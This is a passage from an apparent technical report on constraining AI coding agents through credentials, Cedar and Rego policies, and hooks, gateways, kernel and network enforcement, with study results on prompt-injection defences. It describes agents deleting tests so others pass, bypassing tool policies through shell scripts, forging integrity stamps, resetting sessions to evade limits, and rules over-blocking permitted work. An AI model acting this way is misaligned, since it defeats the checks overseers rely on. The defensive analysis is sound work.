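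Short token lifetimes complicate long tasks. An agent working for three hours with a one-hour token will fail partway through unless something renews the token, and whatever renews it is another credential that needs protection. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from making a nine-second mistake while its token is still valid.

### Separate test and production accounts

A company can give the agent an account for a test system and no account for production. If the agent deletes the test database by mistake, somebody can rebuild it. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but this did not protect it because a token with access to production was on the same machine. The credentials also have to be separate, and the agent must not be able to read the production ones.

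An agent confined to a test system has less information to work with. Test systems usually hold less data than production, and some faults appear only with real volumes or real customers' unusual records. Copying production data into the test system makes the tests more realistic but gives the agent access to personal information. Keeping the two systems similar also takes ongoing work. Railway advises customers to confine its agent tools to non-critical environments where possible. Following that advice leaves a person to investigate faults that occur only in production.

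### Keeping secrets out of the agent's files

An agent that can read a file can use any password or token in it, or copy it into a log or pull request. GitHub's design avoids this by having a proxy hold the credential and forward the agent's requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the credential.

Hosting companies offer a related protection for secrets that an application needs while it runs. Railway lets customers "seal" a secret so that builds and running services still receive it, but nobody can read it through the dashboard or the API. An agent allowed to deploy code could still expose the secret by deploying code that prints it.

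Sealing also makes ordinary work harder. The command-line tool no longer supplies the value when a developer runs the program locally. Railway does not copy sealed values into the temporary environments it creates for pull requests, so a team has to maintain separate test credentials for those environments. When the team replaces a secret, it has to confirm that the new one works before cancelling the old one, which it can no longer look up.

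The inconvenience matters because developers often want agents to retrieve an application's settings. Railway's guide to its agent tools includes an example request to fetch a project's environment variables and save them to a file. These variables are settings that an application reads when it starts, and they often include passwords. If the production secrets were unsealed, that request would create a file much like the one at PocketOS, which the next agent could read.

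### What official guidance requires so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to adapt existing identity controls to agents, but the project has not yet produced requirements that a company could adopt. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is the project's starting draft. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST is using the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision.

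*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has released a summary of the comments and will review further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

In a post based on those comments, NIST says that many of the problems have affected identity management for decades, and advises companies to build on existing standards. The PocketOS case supports this, since a long-lived token with access to a whole account was bad practice before coding agents existed. Crane called it "a 2015-era oversight". Existing standards do not specify how much narrower an agent's permissions should be than those of the person it works for, so for now each company must decide.

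### The invoice page: a list of permissions

At the fictional online shop, the developer who wants a faster invoice page is also on call for emergencies. Her account can change the production database, deploy new versions and read customers' records. The shop therefore creates a separate account for the agent, names her as the person responsible for it, and issues credentials that expire after two hours. The agent runs in a container that contains none of her files.

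| System | What the agent needs | What it must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's repository | Permission to read the code and edit a temporary copy | Permission to push, merge or approve changes, or to alter the pipeline |
| Write job | Permission to request one pull request | The write job's own credential |
| Public issue | Permission to read the issue and its comments | Permission to post comments |
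| Shop's other repositories | Nothing | Any access |
| Test database | Full control, including adding and removing indexes | Real customers' records |
| Production database | Nothing | Any access, including read access |
| Package registry | Permission to download packages | Permission to publish them |
| Hosting account | Nothing | Permission to deploy, delete, read secrets or create tokens |

Because the agent is not allowed to read the production database, it cannot find out how long its index would take to build there or whether new orders would have to wait. It builds the index on 10,000 made-up invoices in less than a second, but the real table has 40 million. The shop could give the agent a read-only account that shows table sizes and query times but no customer records. Alternatively, the developer could look up the figures and paste them into the task, which is slower but needs no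 new credential.

These permissions would stop the agent from repeating the PocketOS deletion, since it has no production credential and cannot access the files where it might find one. They do not stop it from allowing invoices to be sixty seconds out of date. The agent needs to edit tests and download packages to do its job, and the permissions that let it make a necessary correction to a test also let it make a change that hides a fault.

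## Writing rules a machine can enforce

An account's permissions usually apply in all circumstances. If the invoice-page agent had permission to deploy, it could deploy at any hour, whether or not anybody had looked at the change. But many rules that companies want are conditional. A team might let an agent deploy freely to a test system, but to production only after somebody else has approved the new version. Policy-as-code can express such conditions, and a policy engine checks them each time the agent asks to do something.

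### How a policy engine decides

The two main languages for these rules are Rego and Cedar. Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, uses Rego. Amazon Web Services released Cedar as open source and uses it to control agents' tool calls in AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents.

A request to Cedar has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to act on. The context holds other facts about the request, such as the name of an approver. The enforcement point supplies all four, and Cedar returns allow or deny.

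Each policy in Cedar either permits or forbids something. Its scope sets out which principals, actions and resources it covers, and it can have further conditions that begin with `when` or `unless`. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates every policy against the request and combines the results as follows:

1. If any forbid policy applies, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit policy applies, the answer is allow.
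3. If no policy applies, the answer is deny.

Denial by default means nobody has to foresee everything an agent might try. A forbid policy overrides every permit policy, including any added later, so a reader can understand a prohibition without studying the other rules.

Rego is more general and works on any structured data, such as a request or a cloud configuration file. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that a rule has a name, a value and a body, and takes its value if every expression in the body is true. Rules that share a name are alternatives, so a request is allowed if it satisfies any one of three `allow` rules. Rego has no built-in permit or forbid. Engineers choose names such as `allow` and `deny` and write the logic that combines them, so `deny` overrides `allow` only if they write that logic.

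### A policy for the invoice-page agent

Suppose the fictional shop wants the agent to try its faster invoice page on a test system and later request a release to customers. The agent still has no hosting credential. It sends requests to a deployment service, which holds the credential and uses Cedar to check each request. The service can also empty a database, because the agent needs fresh data for each test run.

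The shop has three rules. The agent may deploy to test freely, it may deploy to production only with another party's approval, and it must never delete production data. Every server and database is supposed to have an `environment` label. In Cedar, the policy might look like this:

```
// 1. Deploy to test freely
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource
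) when { resource.environment == "test" };

// 2. Deploy to production with another party's approval
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource
) when {
  resource.environment == "production" &&
  context has approver &&
  context.approver != principal
};

// 3. Empty databases between test runs
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"deleteData",
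  resource
);

// 4. Never delete production data
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deleteData",
  resource
) when { resource.environment == "production" };
```

The shop needs policy 3 because Cedar denies by default, so without it the agent could not empty the test database either. The agent then makes four requests:

| Request | Label and approval | What Cedar finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
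| Deploy to `web-test` | Test | Policy 1 permits it | Allow |
| Deploy to `web-live` | Production, no approver | No policy applies | Deny |
| Delete data in `invoices-live` | Production | Policy 3 permits it, policy 4 forbids it | Deny |
| Delete data in `invoices-2024` | No label | Policy 3 permits it, policy 4 causes an error | Allow |

Policy 2 would permit the second request if it named the developer as approver. The fourth answer is a serious mistake because `invoices-2024` holds real invoices, but the employee who set it up forgot to add the label.

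### How a prohibition can silently fail

Evaluating policy 4 for `invoices-2024` causes an error because Cedar has to read a label that doesn't exist. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, and according to a comment in its source code, the decision is then the same as if the policy did not exist. That leaves policy 3, which permits the deletion.

If the same label were missing from a server, the agent could not deploy. Policies 1 and 2 would both cause errors, no permit would apply, and Cedar would deny the request. A missing fact therefore tends to be safe when a permission depends on it but dangerous when a prohibition does.

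Cedar's developers considered denying every request that causes an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones might suddenly make the application refuse everything. Cedar does report the error alongside its answer, so the shop's deployment service could refuse any request that comes back with one, but the shop has to build that check itself.

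The blog One Cloud Please describes a similar case. A policy forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a value called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. For connections from other networks, the surrounding software omits the value instead of setting it to false. The policy therefore causes an error for exactly the connections it should block, and a general permit lets them in.

An obvious repair makes the problem harder to notice. An engineer can have Cedar check that the label exists before reading it, by changing the condition in policy 4 to `resource has environment && resource.environment == "production"`. This removes the error, but the condition is now false for `invoices-2024`, so the prohibition still doesn't apply. Cedar allows the deletion and no longer reports anything unusual. A better repair forbids deletion everywhere except in resources with a test label:

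```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"deleteData",
  resource
) unless {
  resource has environment &&
  resource.environment == "test"
};
```

The shop could also narrow policy 3 to permit deletion only in test. Then a missing label would leave the agent without permission.

Rego has a similar trap. If an expression refers to missing data, its value is undefined, which is neither true nor false, and the rule that contains it produces nothing. Open Policy Agent's guide warns that this includes comparisons with `!=`. The rule `deny if input.environment != "test"` therefore doesn't cover an unlabelled database. The rule `deny if not input.environment == "test"` does, because `not` turns an undefined result into true.

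Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends using the `default` keyword for access control, so that `allow` is false rather than undefined when a field is missing. This protects a policy whose `allow` rules depend on that field. But if `allow` depends on the absence of a denial, the missing field removes the denial and `allow` becomes true despite the default.

A missing field can stop a rule from producing a result even when the decision doesn't depend on that field. In one example in Open Policy Agent's guide, a rule should deny a user whose location is not on an approved list. It produces nothing because the username is missing, although the rule uses the username only in its error message.

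### What software can prove about a policy

Cedar's validator can catch some of these mistakes before anyone uses the policy. It compares policies with a schema, which lists the types of principal, action and resource in an application, the attributes each type has, and which attributes are optional. It reports misspelt names, comparisons between text and numbers, and conditions that can never be true. If the shop's schema made `environment` optional, the validator would reject the original policy 4 for reading the label without checking that it exists. It would accept the version with the obvious repair, although that version also fails when the label is missing.

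Cedar's developers have proved that a policy that passes validation cannot cause most kinds of error. They wrote a model of the validator in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test that the production validator behaves the same way. The proof does not cover errors caused by sums too large for Cedar to store, references to entities that don't exist or, outside the validator's strict mode, malformed values such as a bad IP address.

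The proof also assumes that the application's data matches the schema. If the schema requires `environment`, the original policy 4 passes validation but still causes an error when the service requests a decision about `invoices-2024`. Cedar can check requests and data against the schema, but only if the application calls those checks. Changing the schema can also make old policies cause errors, so the shop would need to validate them again.

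Automated analysis can answer questions about every possible request. Cedar policies have no loops and always finish, which makes it practical to translate them into logical formulas and have a solver search for a counterexample. An engineer could ask whether a new version of the rules allows anything the old version denied, and the solver would either find such a request or prove that none exists. The solver could also prove that the shop's agent can never delete data from a database labelled as production. The agent could still empty `invoices-2024`, because that database lacks the label and the proof doesn't cover it.

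Proofs of this kind can't show that a policy expresses what its writers meant. Cedar's documentation makes the user responsible for that. Policy 2, for instance, checks only that the approver is not the agent itself. The shop probably meant to require a person's approval, but if it later sets up a second agent with its own account, each agent could approve the other's deployments.

Open Policy Agent's guide describes a common mistake that still produces a valid rule. An engineer wants to confirm that no application is named "bitcoin-miner", but writes a rule that checks whether some application has a different name. The rule is true as soon as one such application exists, even if "bitcoin-miner" is also running.

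### What is in the instruction files

Teams write many of their rules for agents in ordinary English, in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the model's input. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these files in 64 popular public projects, as they stood on 23 May 2026, to find out how many of the rules software could enforce.

The 84 files contained 2,116 statements. Of these, 64 per cent were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses. The mix varied widely, with no policies at all in one project and 97 per cent in another. Zheng and colleagues then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a check would have to observe:

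| What a check would have to observe | Share of policies (per cent) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17 | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38 | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29 | "Never push to main directly." |
| The order of several events, or where data went | 16 | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

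All rows but the first, covering 83 per cent of the policies, concern something software could observe. Only 26.4 per cent of those policies, or about 300 of the full 1,361, contained everything needed to write a check. Another 64.2 per cent depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4 per cent depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval."

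Language models labelled the statements, and human reviewers found the labels correct in a sample of 100. The data comes disproportionately from projects that build AI agents, so the shares may differ at an ordinary company.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the concrete rules because it has already read the project and knows the task. They are right that generic rules can't cover most of what teams ask for, but engineers can write the rules for project-dependent policies, which are the largest group. For example, an engineer who knows the test command can write it into a rule once, and the rule will remain correct until the command changes. Some task-dependent rules don't need a model either. A rule about updating dependencies can check for an approver, as policy 2 does, and a similar rule would have stopped the invoice-page agent from adding its caching package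 without being asked.

### A model that translates instructions into rules

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried having models write them. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes Rego rules for computing infrastructure. Open Policy Agent's own check covers only whether a rule is well formed, so an outside expert has to review what the rule means and accept or reject it.

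The expert has to look for errors like the one in their worked example. The model was instructed to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores, and it wrote a rule that denies any machine whose core count is not four. The rule looks right, but it would not deny a machine whose description omits the core count, because of how Rego treats missing data.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) replaces the expert with automatic checks. The system first builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts Cedar rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy. Cedar's tools check the draft for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that can never apply. The system sends any errors back to the model, with up to three retries. Gemini 2.5 Flash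 then checks whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that read and update medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written an artificial one with 88 rules and coded protections for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave their system the same 88 rules, then replayed recordings of agents at work through the Cedar policies it produced.

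In the recordings that already had the hand-coded protections, no agent broke any of the 23 rules. Cedar still blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs with prompts designed to provoke violations. In many of the runs it did not block, the agent never tried to change a record. When the agent did try to change one, Cedar blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs and all 32 runs with provoking prompts.

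Mondl and colleagues' rules stopped the agent almost every time on the ordinary tasks, where it was supposed to update records. The most frequent causes were two rules that require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. Mondl and colleagues take the extra blocks as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. That may be so, and the blocks may be faithful to the written policy, but a single rule against all changes would have scored 100 per cent, so the block rate can't distinguish a good translation from an excessively strict one. The study set out to measure coverage and did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off altogether.

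The study reports that the system covered more than 23 of the 88 rules, but doesn't give the exact number. Of the 39 prohibitions in its appendix, 19 have labels that trace them to the written policy. The other 20 come from the earlier team's software, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed into Cedar. These counts don't show how many written rules the system covered, because one prohibition can cover several rules or only part of one. Four of the policy document's eight sections have no Cedar rules. They concern matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, for which the appendix gives no strict test.

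The published rules have several problems. The first policy permits everything, so denial by default never takes effect and all the protection depends on the prohibitions. Many prohibitions check whether a fact is present before reading it, so they do nothing when it is absent. The harness blocks an action if the policy engine fails, but skipping a missing fact causes no error. The two confirmation rules test the same fact, but if the record of the user's confirmation is missing, only one of them blocks the change. Both applied 416 times in the replay, so the replay did not reveal this difference.

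Two other rules together block every routine order that states its priority. One forbids an urgent order unless the user asked for urgency. The other, which came from the earlier team's software, forbids any order whose stated priority is not "stat", the medical term for immediately. An automatic check for contradictions may not catch this problem, because both rules allow an urgent order when the user asked for urgency.

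Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier requests, so separate software has to examine the conversation and pass the results to Cedar. One rule blocks a prescription until the user has confirmed a check for allergies. According to the appendix, the separate software looks for an earlier user message that matches a word pattern that includes "checked" and "none". An unrelated "none" might count as confirmation, and Cedar would then apply the rule correctly but to false information.

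### Letting a model write the rules that bind it

An agent that misreads an instruction while writing a rule can do more harm than one that misreads it during a single task, because the policy engine will repeat the mistake on every later request. Prompt injection is also more serious, because hostile text in a document the model is translating into a rule could become a lasting permission. And an agent whose task is blocked has a reason to write a more permissive rule, just as the agents GitLab describes delete tests so that the remaining ones pass.

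Zheng and colleagues propose a partial answer, in which a running agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken those that were in place before it started. They intend the agent's own rules to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. If an attacker takes over, the agent may be left with no rules of its own, but the earlier ones still apply. However, the design protects every rule in place at the start, even one written by another agent. The running agent can't change such a rule in its own favour, but somebody still has to check whether the rule was bad to begin with.

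Cedar suits this arrangement because a forbid policy can never grant access. If the shop lets a model add only forbid policies, the worst the model can do is block legitimate work. In Rego, an extra `allow` rule gives requests another way to be approved, so the shop would have to control which rules a model may add.

Cedar's documentation warns against building policies by joining pieces of text. In its example, an attacker who controls one piece closes the policy early and turns the rest into a comment, leaving a policy that permits everyone to do everything. An agent that copies a name from a public issue into a new policy could create the same vulnerability. Cedar's templates avoid this by keeping the policy's structure fixed and filling in only particular values.

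### Looking after the rules as software

Rules that control software changes need at least as much care as the software itself. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examines how teams manage their agents' instruction and configuration files and proposes a better system for managing them. Its evidence that teams manage these files poorly is much stronger than its evidence for the proposed system.

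The study covered 10,008 public GitHub repositories, 846 of which had at least one agent configuration file. Of the 6,145 such files, 58 per cent had a single commit, so nobody had revised them since they were added. Pipeline files for GitHub Actions had a median of seven commits. Much of this difference comes from age, since the typical agent file was four months old and the typical pipeline file seventeen. But agent files also had fewer commits per month, with a median of 0.4 against 0.6 for pipeline files. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a file that rarely changes may already be correct.

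Madatha gives most weight to copying. After allowing for forks, which are deliberate copies of a whole repository, about 10 per cent of the configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories. Madatha presents this as a finding about agent configuration, but about 80 per cent of the files behind the figure are ordinary pipeline files, so the share among agent files alone could be higher or lower. Copying matters because a team that copies a file with a bad instruction won't be told when the original author corrects the instruction.

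Only 31 of the agent files, or 0.5 per cent, declared what the agent was permitted to do, compared with 33 per cent of the pipeline files. Madatha calls this result indicative, because agent files have no standard format for permission declarations and the software that searched for these declarations made mistakes. A missing declaration doesn't prove that an agent was unrestricted, since a team can set permissions elsewhere.

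The proposed system, Rel(AI)Build, stores approved agent definitions in a central registry with a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It refuses to install a definition whose hash doesn't match. It also assigns each agent one of five permission levels, blocks commands associated with known attacks, and stops the agent from moving to the next phase of work until it meets set conditions. In tests, the system caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden commands. Madatha built these cases for the system to detect and acknowledges that they don't show how well it works in real use.

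Some of the protection is also weaker than it may appear. The record of installed files has a stamp to reveal changes, but any program that runs under the same user account can read the key and forge the stamp. An agent that shares a developer's account could rewrite its own instructions and forge the stamp to hide the change. Another check compares the words in a file with those in an approved version and raises a warning when the similarity score falls below 0.80. If someone deletes the word "never" from a file of 100 different words, the score is 0.99, so the check raises no warning.

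Ordinary version control and review would catch that deletion if somebody reads the change. In the invented example, the shop keeps its Cedar policies in a separate repository, which the agent can read but not change. Two engineers own the policies, and each must approve the other's changes. The four requests from the table become automatic tests that run whenever somebody changes a policy. The fourth request should be denied, so the original policy 4 fails that test and the repaired version passes.

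The agent's instruction file needs similar protection, but banning all edits would be inconvenient. Zheng and colleagues note that agents increasingly maintain these files, and an agent may well be the first to notice that the test command has changed. The shop lets the agent propose an edit in a separate pull request, which an owner must approve. Until then, the harness loads the last approved version, so the agent can't give itself new instructions mid-task.

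The labels also need an owner, because Cedar uses them to decide what to allow. Cedar's documentation advises protecting both the policies and the data used in decisions from attackers. If the agent could change the label on `invoices-live` from production to test, it could delete every invoice without changing any rules. The shop therefore lets only its two policy owners change labels, and the deployment service does not act on unlabeled databases.

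## Enforcing the rules while the agent works

A policy engine can refuse only the requests that reach it. Suppose the invented online shop keeps 200 old invoices on a disk attached to its test machine. The accountants have checked them by hand, and the tests compare new invoices with them. A Cedar policy forbids the agent from using its delete tool on these reference invoices, but the agent also has a command line. When a test fails, the agent writes and runs a short shell script, `reset.sh`, that empties the invoice folder. The policy engine doesn't block the script because the agent never called the delete tool.

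The agent need not be hostile to do this, since clearing out old files is a normal thing to try when tests fail. The shop could check the agent's actions in four places, and what each check can observe of `reset.sh` differs a great deal:

| Enforcement point | What it checks | What it can observe of `reset.sh` | What the agent gets back after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Each tool call the model requests | The command `bash reset.sh` | A message from the rule's author, or a pause while the user decides |
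| Gateway in front of the tools | Calls to the tools behind it | Nothing | A standard denial |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | 200 deletions by a program the agent started | Usually a bare "permission denied" |
| Network | Connections to other machines | Nothing, because the disk is local | A failed connection |

### Hooks in the harness

A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that run in such hooks. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, substitute another one, or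 have the model reconsider, which is only soft enforcement because it relies on the model's judgment.

The harness holds the whole conversation, so a hook can use that context to ask the user a sensible question. The hook has much less information about what a command does once it starts. AgentSpec has a condition for destructive commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and that condition would catch the agent emptying the folder directly. A hook that matches only the text of the command would allow `bash reset.sh`, even if the script empties the same folder. The hook could read the script, but the script might call another script or a compiled program.

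In tests on a fixed set of prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability, AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead of a person, the rules identified 87 per cent of the risky code. The rules o1 wrote for household robots identified only 71 per cent of the hazards.

### A gateway: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

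A gateway is a server that sits between the agent and its remote tools. Amazon Web Services released the policy feature of its AgentCore gateway for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Policy Overview* follows one request through it, a refund of $450 to a shop's customer:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call together with a token that identifies the user.
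2. The gateway builds a Cedar request. It takes the principal from the token and the action from the tool's name, and puts the order number and the amount into the context. The resource is the gateway itself.
3. The policy engine compares the request with its policies, one of which lets this user process refunds below $500.
4. The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool. If the amount had been $600, it would have returned an error instead.

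AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model cannot alter the user's identity in the token but does write the tool's arguments. A limit on the refund still works, because the tool pays out the amount that the engine checked. But a policy that relied on an argument called `approved` would be worthless, because the model could set it to "true". The invented shop's deployment service therefore has to take the approver's name from its own records, never from the agent's request.

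The gateway also omits any tool that the policies would always deny from the list it gives the agent. It can still deny a particular call to a listed tool, because it doesn't know the call's arguments when it builds the list. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows an example refusal with the reason "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". The agent learns from this that policy blocked the call, but not which rule to satisfy or what to do instead.

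Before enforcing its policies, a team can run them in a log-only mode to see what they would block. AWS warns that a gateway without permission to query the policy engine denies every tool call, which is inconvenient but safe.

AWS describes the gateway as "a single checkpoint the LLM can’t circumvent", but the same article says that enforcement covers only tool calls sent through the gateway. `reset.sh` runs on the agent's own machine, so the gateway doesn't check it. A company could remove the command line, which would work for an agent that answers customers' questions but not for one that has to compile and test code. A smaller gap is that the gateway always allows the agent's requests to tool servers for "resources", such as documents. A company that offered customer records as a resource would have no policy check on who reads them.

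### The operating system: ActPlane

A program must go through the operating system to delete a file, start another program or open a connection, no matter how many scripts separate it from the agent. Their survey of instruction files led Zheng and colleagues to build ActPlane, which checks the agent's actions at the operating-system level.

Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the rules and a small checking engine into the kernel, the core of Linux, where the agent cannot change them. Each rule specifies who is acting, which operation it covers and what should happen. It can also include a condition about earlier events and a reason for the agent to read. The shop's rule would cover any attempt by the agent, or any program descended from it, to delete or overwrite a reference invoice.

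ActPlane puts a label on the agent's process, and every process it starts inherits that label. The agent runs `reset.sh` by starting the `bash` program, which starts `rm`, so both carry the label. `rm` then calls the kernel to delete the first invoice. Because the process is labelled and the folder is protected, the engine applies the rule's effect. A "block" rule stops the operation before it happens. A "kill" rule ends the process, though only after the operation, so it suits a compromised agent that shouldn't get another try. A "notify" rule lets the operation through and sends the agent advice.

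ActPlane does not inspect file contents. A rule that names the `git` program also doesn't cover a home-made program that does the same job, although the engine can still check that program's file writes and connections. The largest gap is work that runs on another server. If the reference invoices were rows in the test database, the kernel could detect a connection to the database but not the command to delete the rows. The database would have to block that command, so the shop would revoke the agent account's permission to delete from that table.

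### The network

A firewall such as the one GitHub puts around its agents checks where each connection goes. It covers every program on the machine, including any the agent has written, and nobody has to list the tools in advance. It would stop `reset.sh` from sending the invoices to an unknown website, but not from deleting them.

Data can still leave through an approved address. In the GitLost demonstration, private data leaked through a comment on GitHub, a site that a coding agent's firewall can hardly block. Most traffic is also encrypted, so a simple firewall can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading customer records to the same address. When a connection is refused, the agent may mistake the refusal for an ordinary outage and waste time retrying or searching for another copy of the file.

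### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the shop gives its agent 50 real order histories so that the agent can reproduce the slow page. The agent may read these records and may download packages from the internet, but it must not contact an outside address after reading the records, because a hostile comment on the public issue could cause it to send them out. A check that evaluates each call separately will approve both the read and the later connection, since neither breaks a rule by itself.

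Zheng and colleagues found at least one rule about the order of events or the movement of data in 81 per cent of the projects they surveyed. Enforcing such a rule requires a record of what has already happened, which Cedar does not keep.

AgentCore adds this record with Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar. The policy engine stores each session's events, and rules can refer to them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may transfer money only to an account it looked up within the past hour. This rule stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. The engine compares the account in the new request with the one the earlier lookup returned. If the agent skipped the lookup or looked up a different account, the engine denies the transfer.

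However, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session begins with an empty history. AWS warns that a determined caller can therefore reset a limit on the number of transfers. An agent could get around the shop's rule about customer data in the same way, because the new session would have no record of the read. The rule about looking up an account first would still hold, because the engine denies a transfer when the session has no recorded lookup. Losing the record has the same effect as a missing label in Cedar. The harness should therefore set the identifier somewhere the agent can't change it.

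AWS's *Temporal policies* gives 24 hours as the longest period a condition can cover, so a prohibition on network access would lapse a day after the agent read the records. The history also covers only calls through the gateway, so it would not show that the agent had opened a customer file from the command line.

ActPlane instead gives any process that reads the order histories a "customer data" label, which spreads to every file that process writes and every process it starts. If any of those processes tries to connect to an outside address, the engine blocks the connection. This works even if the agent copies the records into a file with a harmless name and has another script send it.

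But labels spread too far because ActPlane marks the whole process, even if the data it later sends has nothing to do with customers. The labels also do not expire, so after reading the order histories once, the agent could no longer download a package. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new process when labels accumulate. The shop could also have the agent download its packages before it reads the order histories.

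Other systems track data inside the agent's loop. Zheng and colleagues describe two from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES. Both label the data that passes between the model and its tools, and can block a tool call that would send private data to the wrong place. Neither can follow data into a script the agent runs, because the script's actions are not tool calls.

### How well enforcement works in tests

Zheng and colleagues tested the difference using 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they had an agent write five work sessions. Two sessions obeyed the rule and three broke it, one with a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. They replayed each session up to the decisive action, then let the tested agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-27B, continue for up to five more steps. A model judged whether the agent ended up complying.

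| Enforcement | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane, refusing without a reason | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane, giving the reason | 86 | 18 |

The systems did about equally well on direct tool calls, but the three tool-level systems caught almost none of the violations inside harmless-looking files. The researchers made two-thirds of the test's violations indirect, so ActPlane's lead would shrink with an agent that mostly used its tools directly. ActPlane's errors came mainly from rules that a model had translated too narrowly or too broadly. One round of corrections raised its detection rate from 77 to 95 per cent, though the researchers measured this on the same sessions that had prompted the corrections.

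ActPlane slowed work only slightly. With 32 rules loaded, it lengthened a typical agent session by 1.9 per cent and a Linux compile, which puts a much heavier load on the kernel, by 6.5 per cent. No rule fired during these measurements.

In a second test, ActPlane cut unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28 across 361 workplace tasks. The test favoured ActPlane, because the tasks themselves required something harmful, such as leaking credentials, and a model wrote the rules after reading the task. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent would have done safely without it.

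*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks only tool calls but tailors the rules to the task. A model reads the user's request and lists the calls the task should need, and ordinary software blocks the rest. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the agent may read emails but not send them. If the agent needs another tool partway through, the model proposes a new set of rules, and a solver like the one that analyses Cedar policies compares it with the old set. A stricter set takes effect at once, but one that allows anything new needs approval.

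Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. It cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench, which covers a wider range of attacks. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful on both benchmarks. Only 6 per cent of the rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

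*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may persuade the model to loosen the rules. The solver addresses this risk only if someone reviews the expansions, and Progent has a setting that approves them all automatically. The paper also notes that Progent doesn't defend against attacks on what the agent writes. For example, an attack could still cause an agent that can't send email to give its user false information.

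Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write a policy as a small Python program, along with a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. Automatic tests look for errors, and a verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the statement. If the proof fails, the model gets the counterexample and tries again. On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard stopped every attack against all four models. So did a simpler guard, in which a model read the same policy and judged each action. The two differed in how much useful work survived:

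| Model | Attacks that succeed without a defence (%) | Tasks completed with no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack, simple guard (%) | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard's proof does not guarantee that the policy program receives correct facts. While the agent works, another model extracts those facts from its output, such as the recipient of an email. If that model gets the recipient wrong, the program correctly applies the policy to the wrong person. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a user has to check whether the formal statement expresses what was intended.

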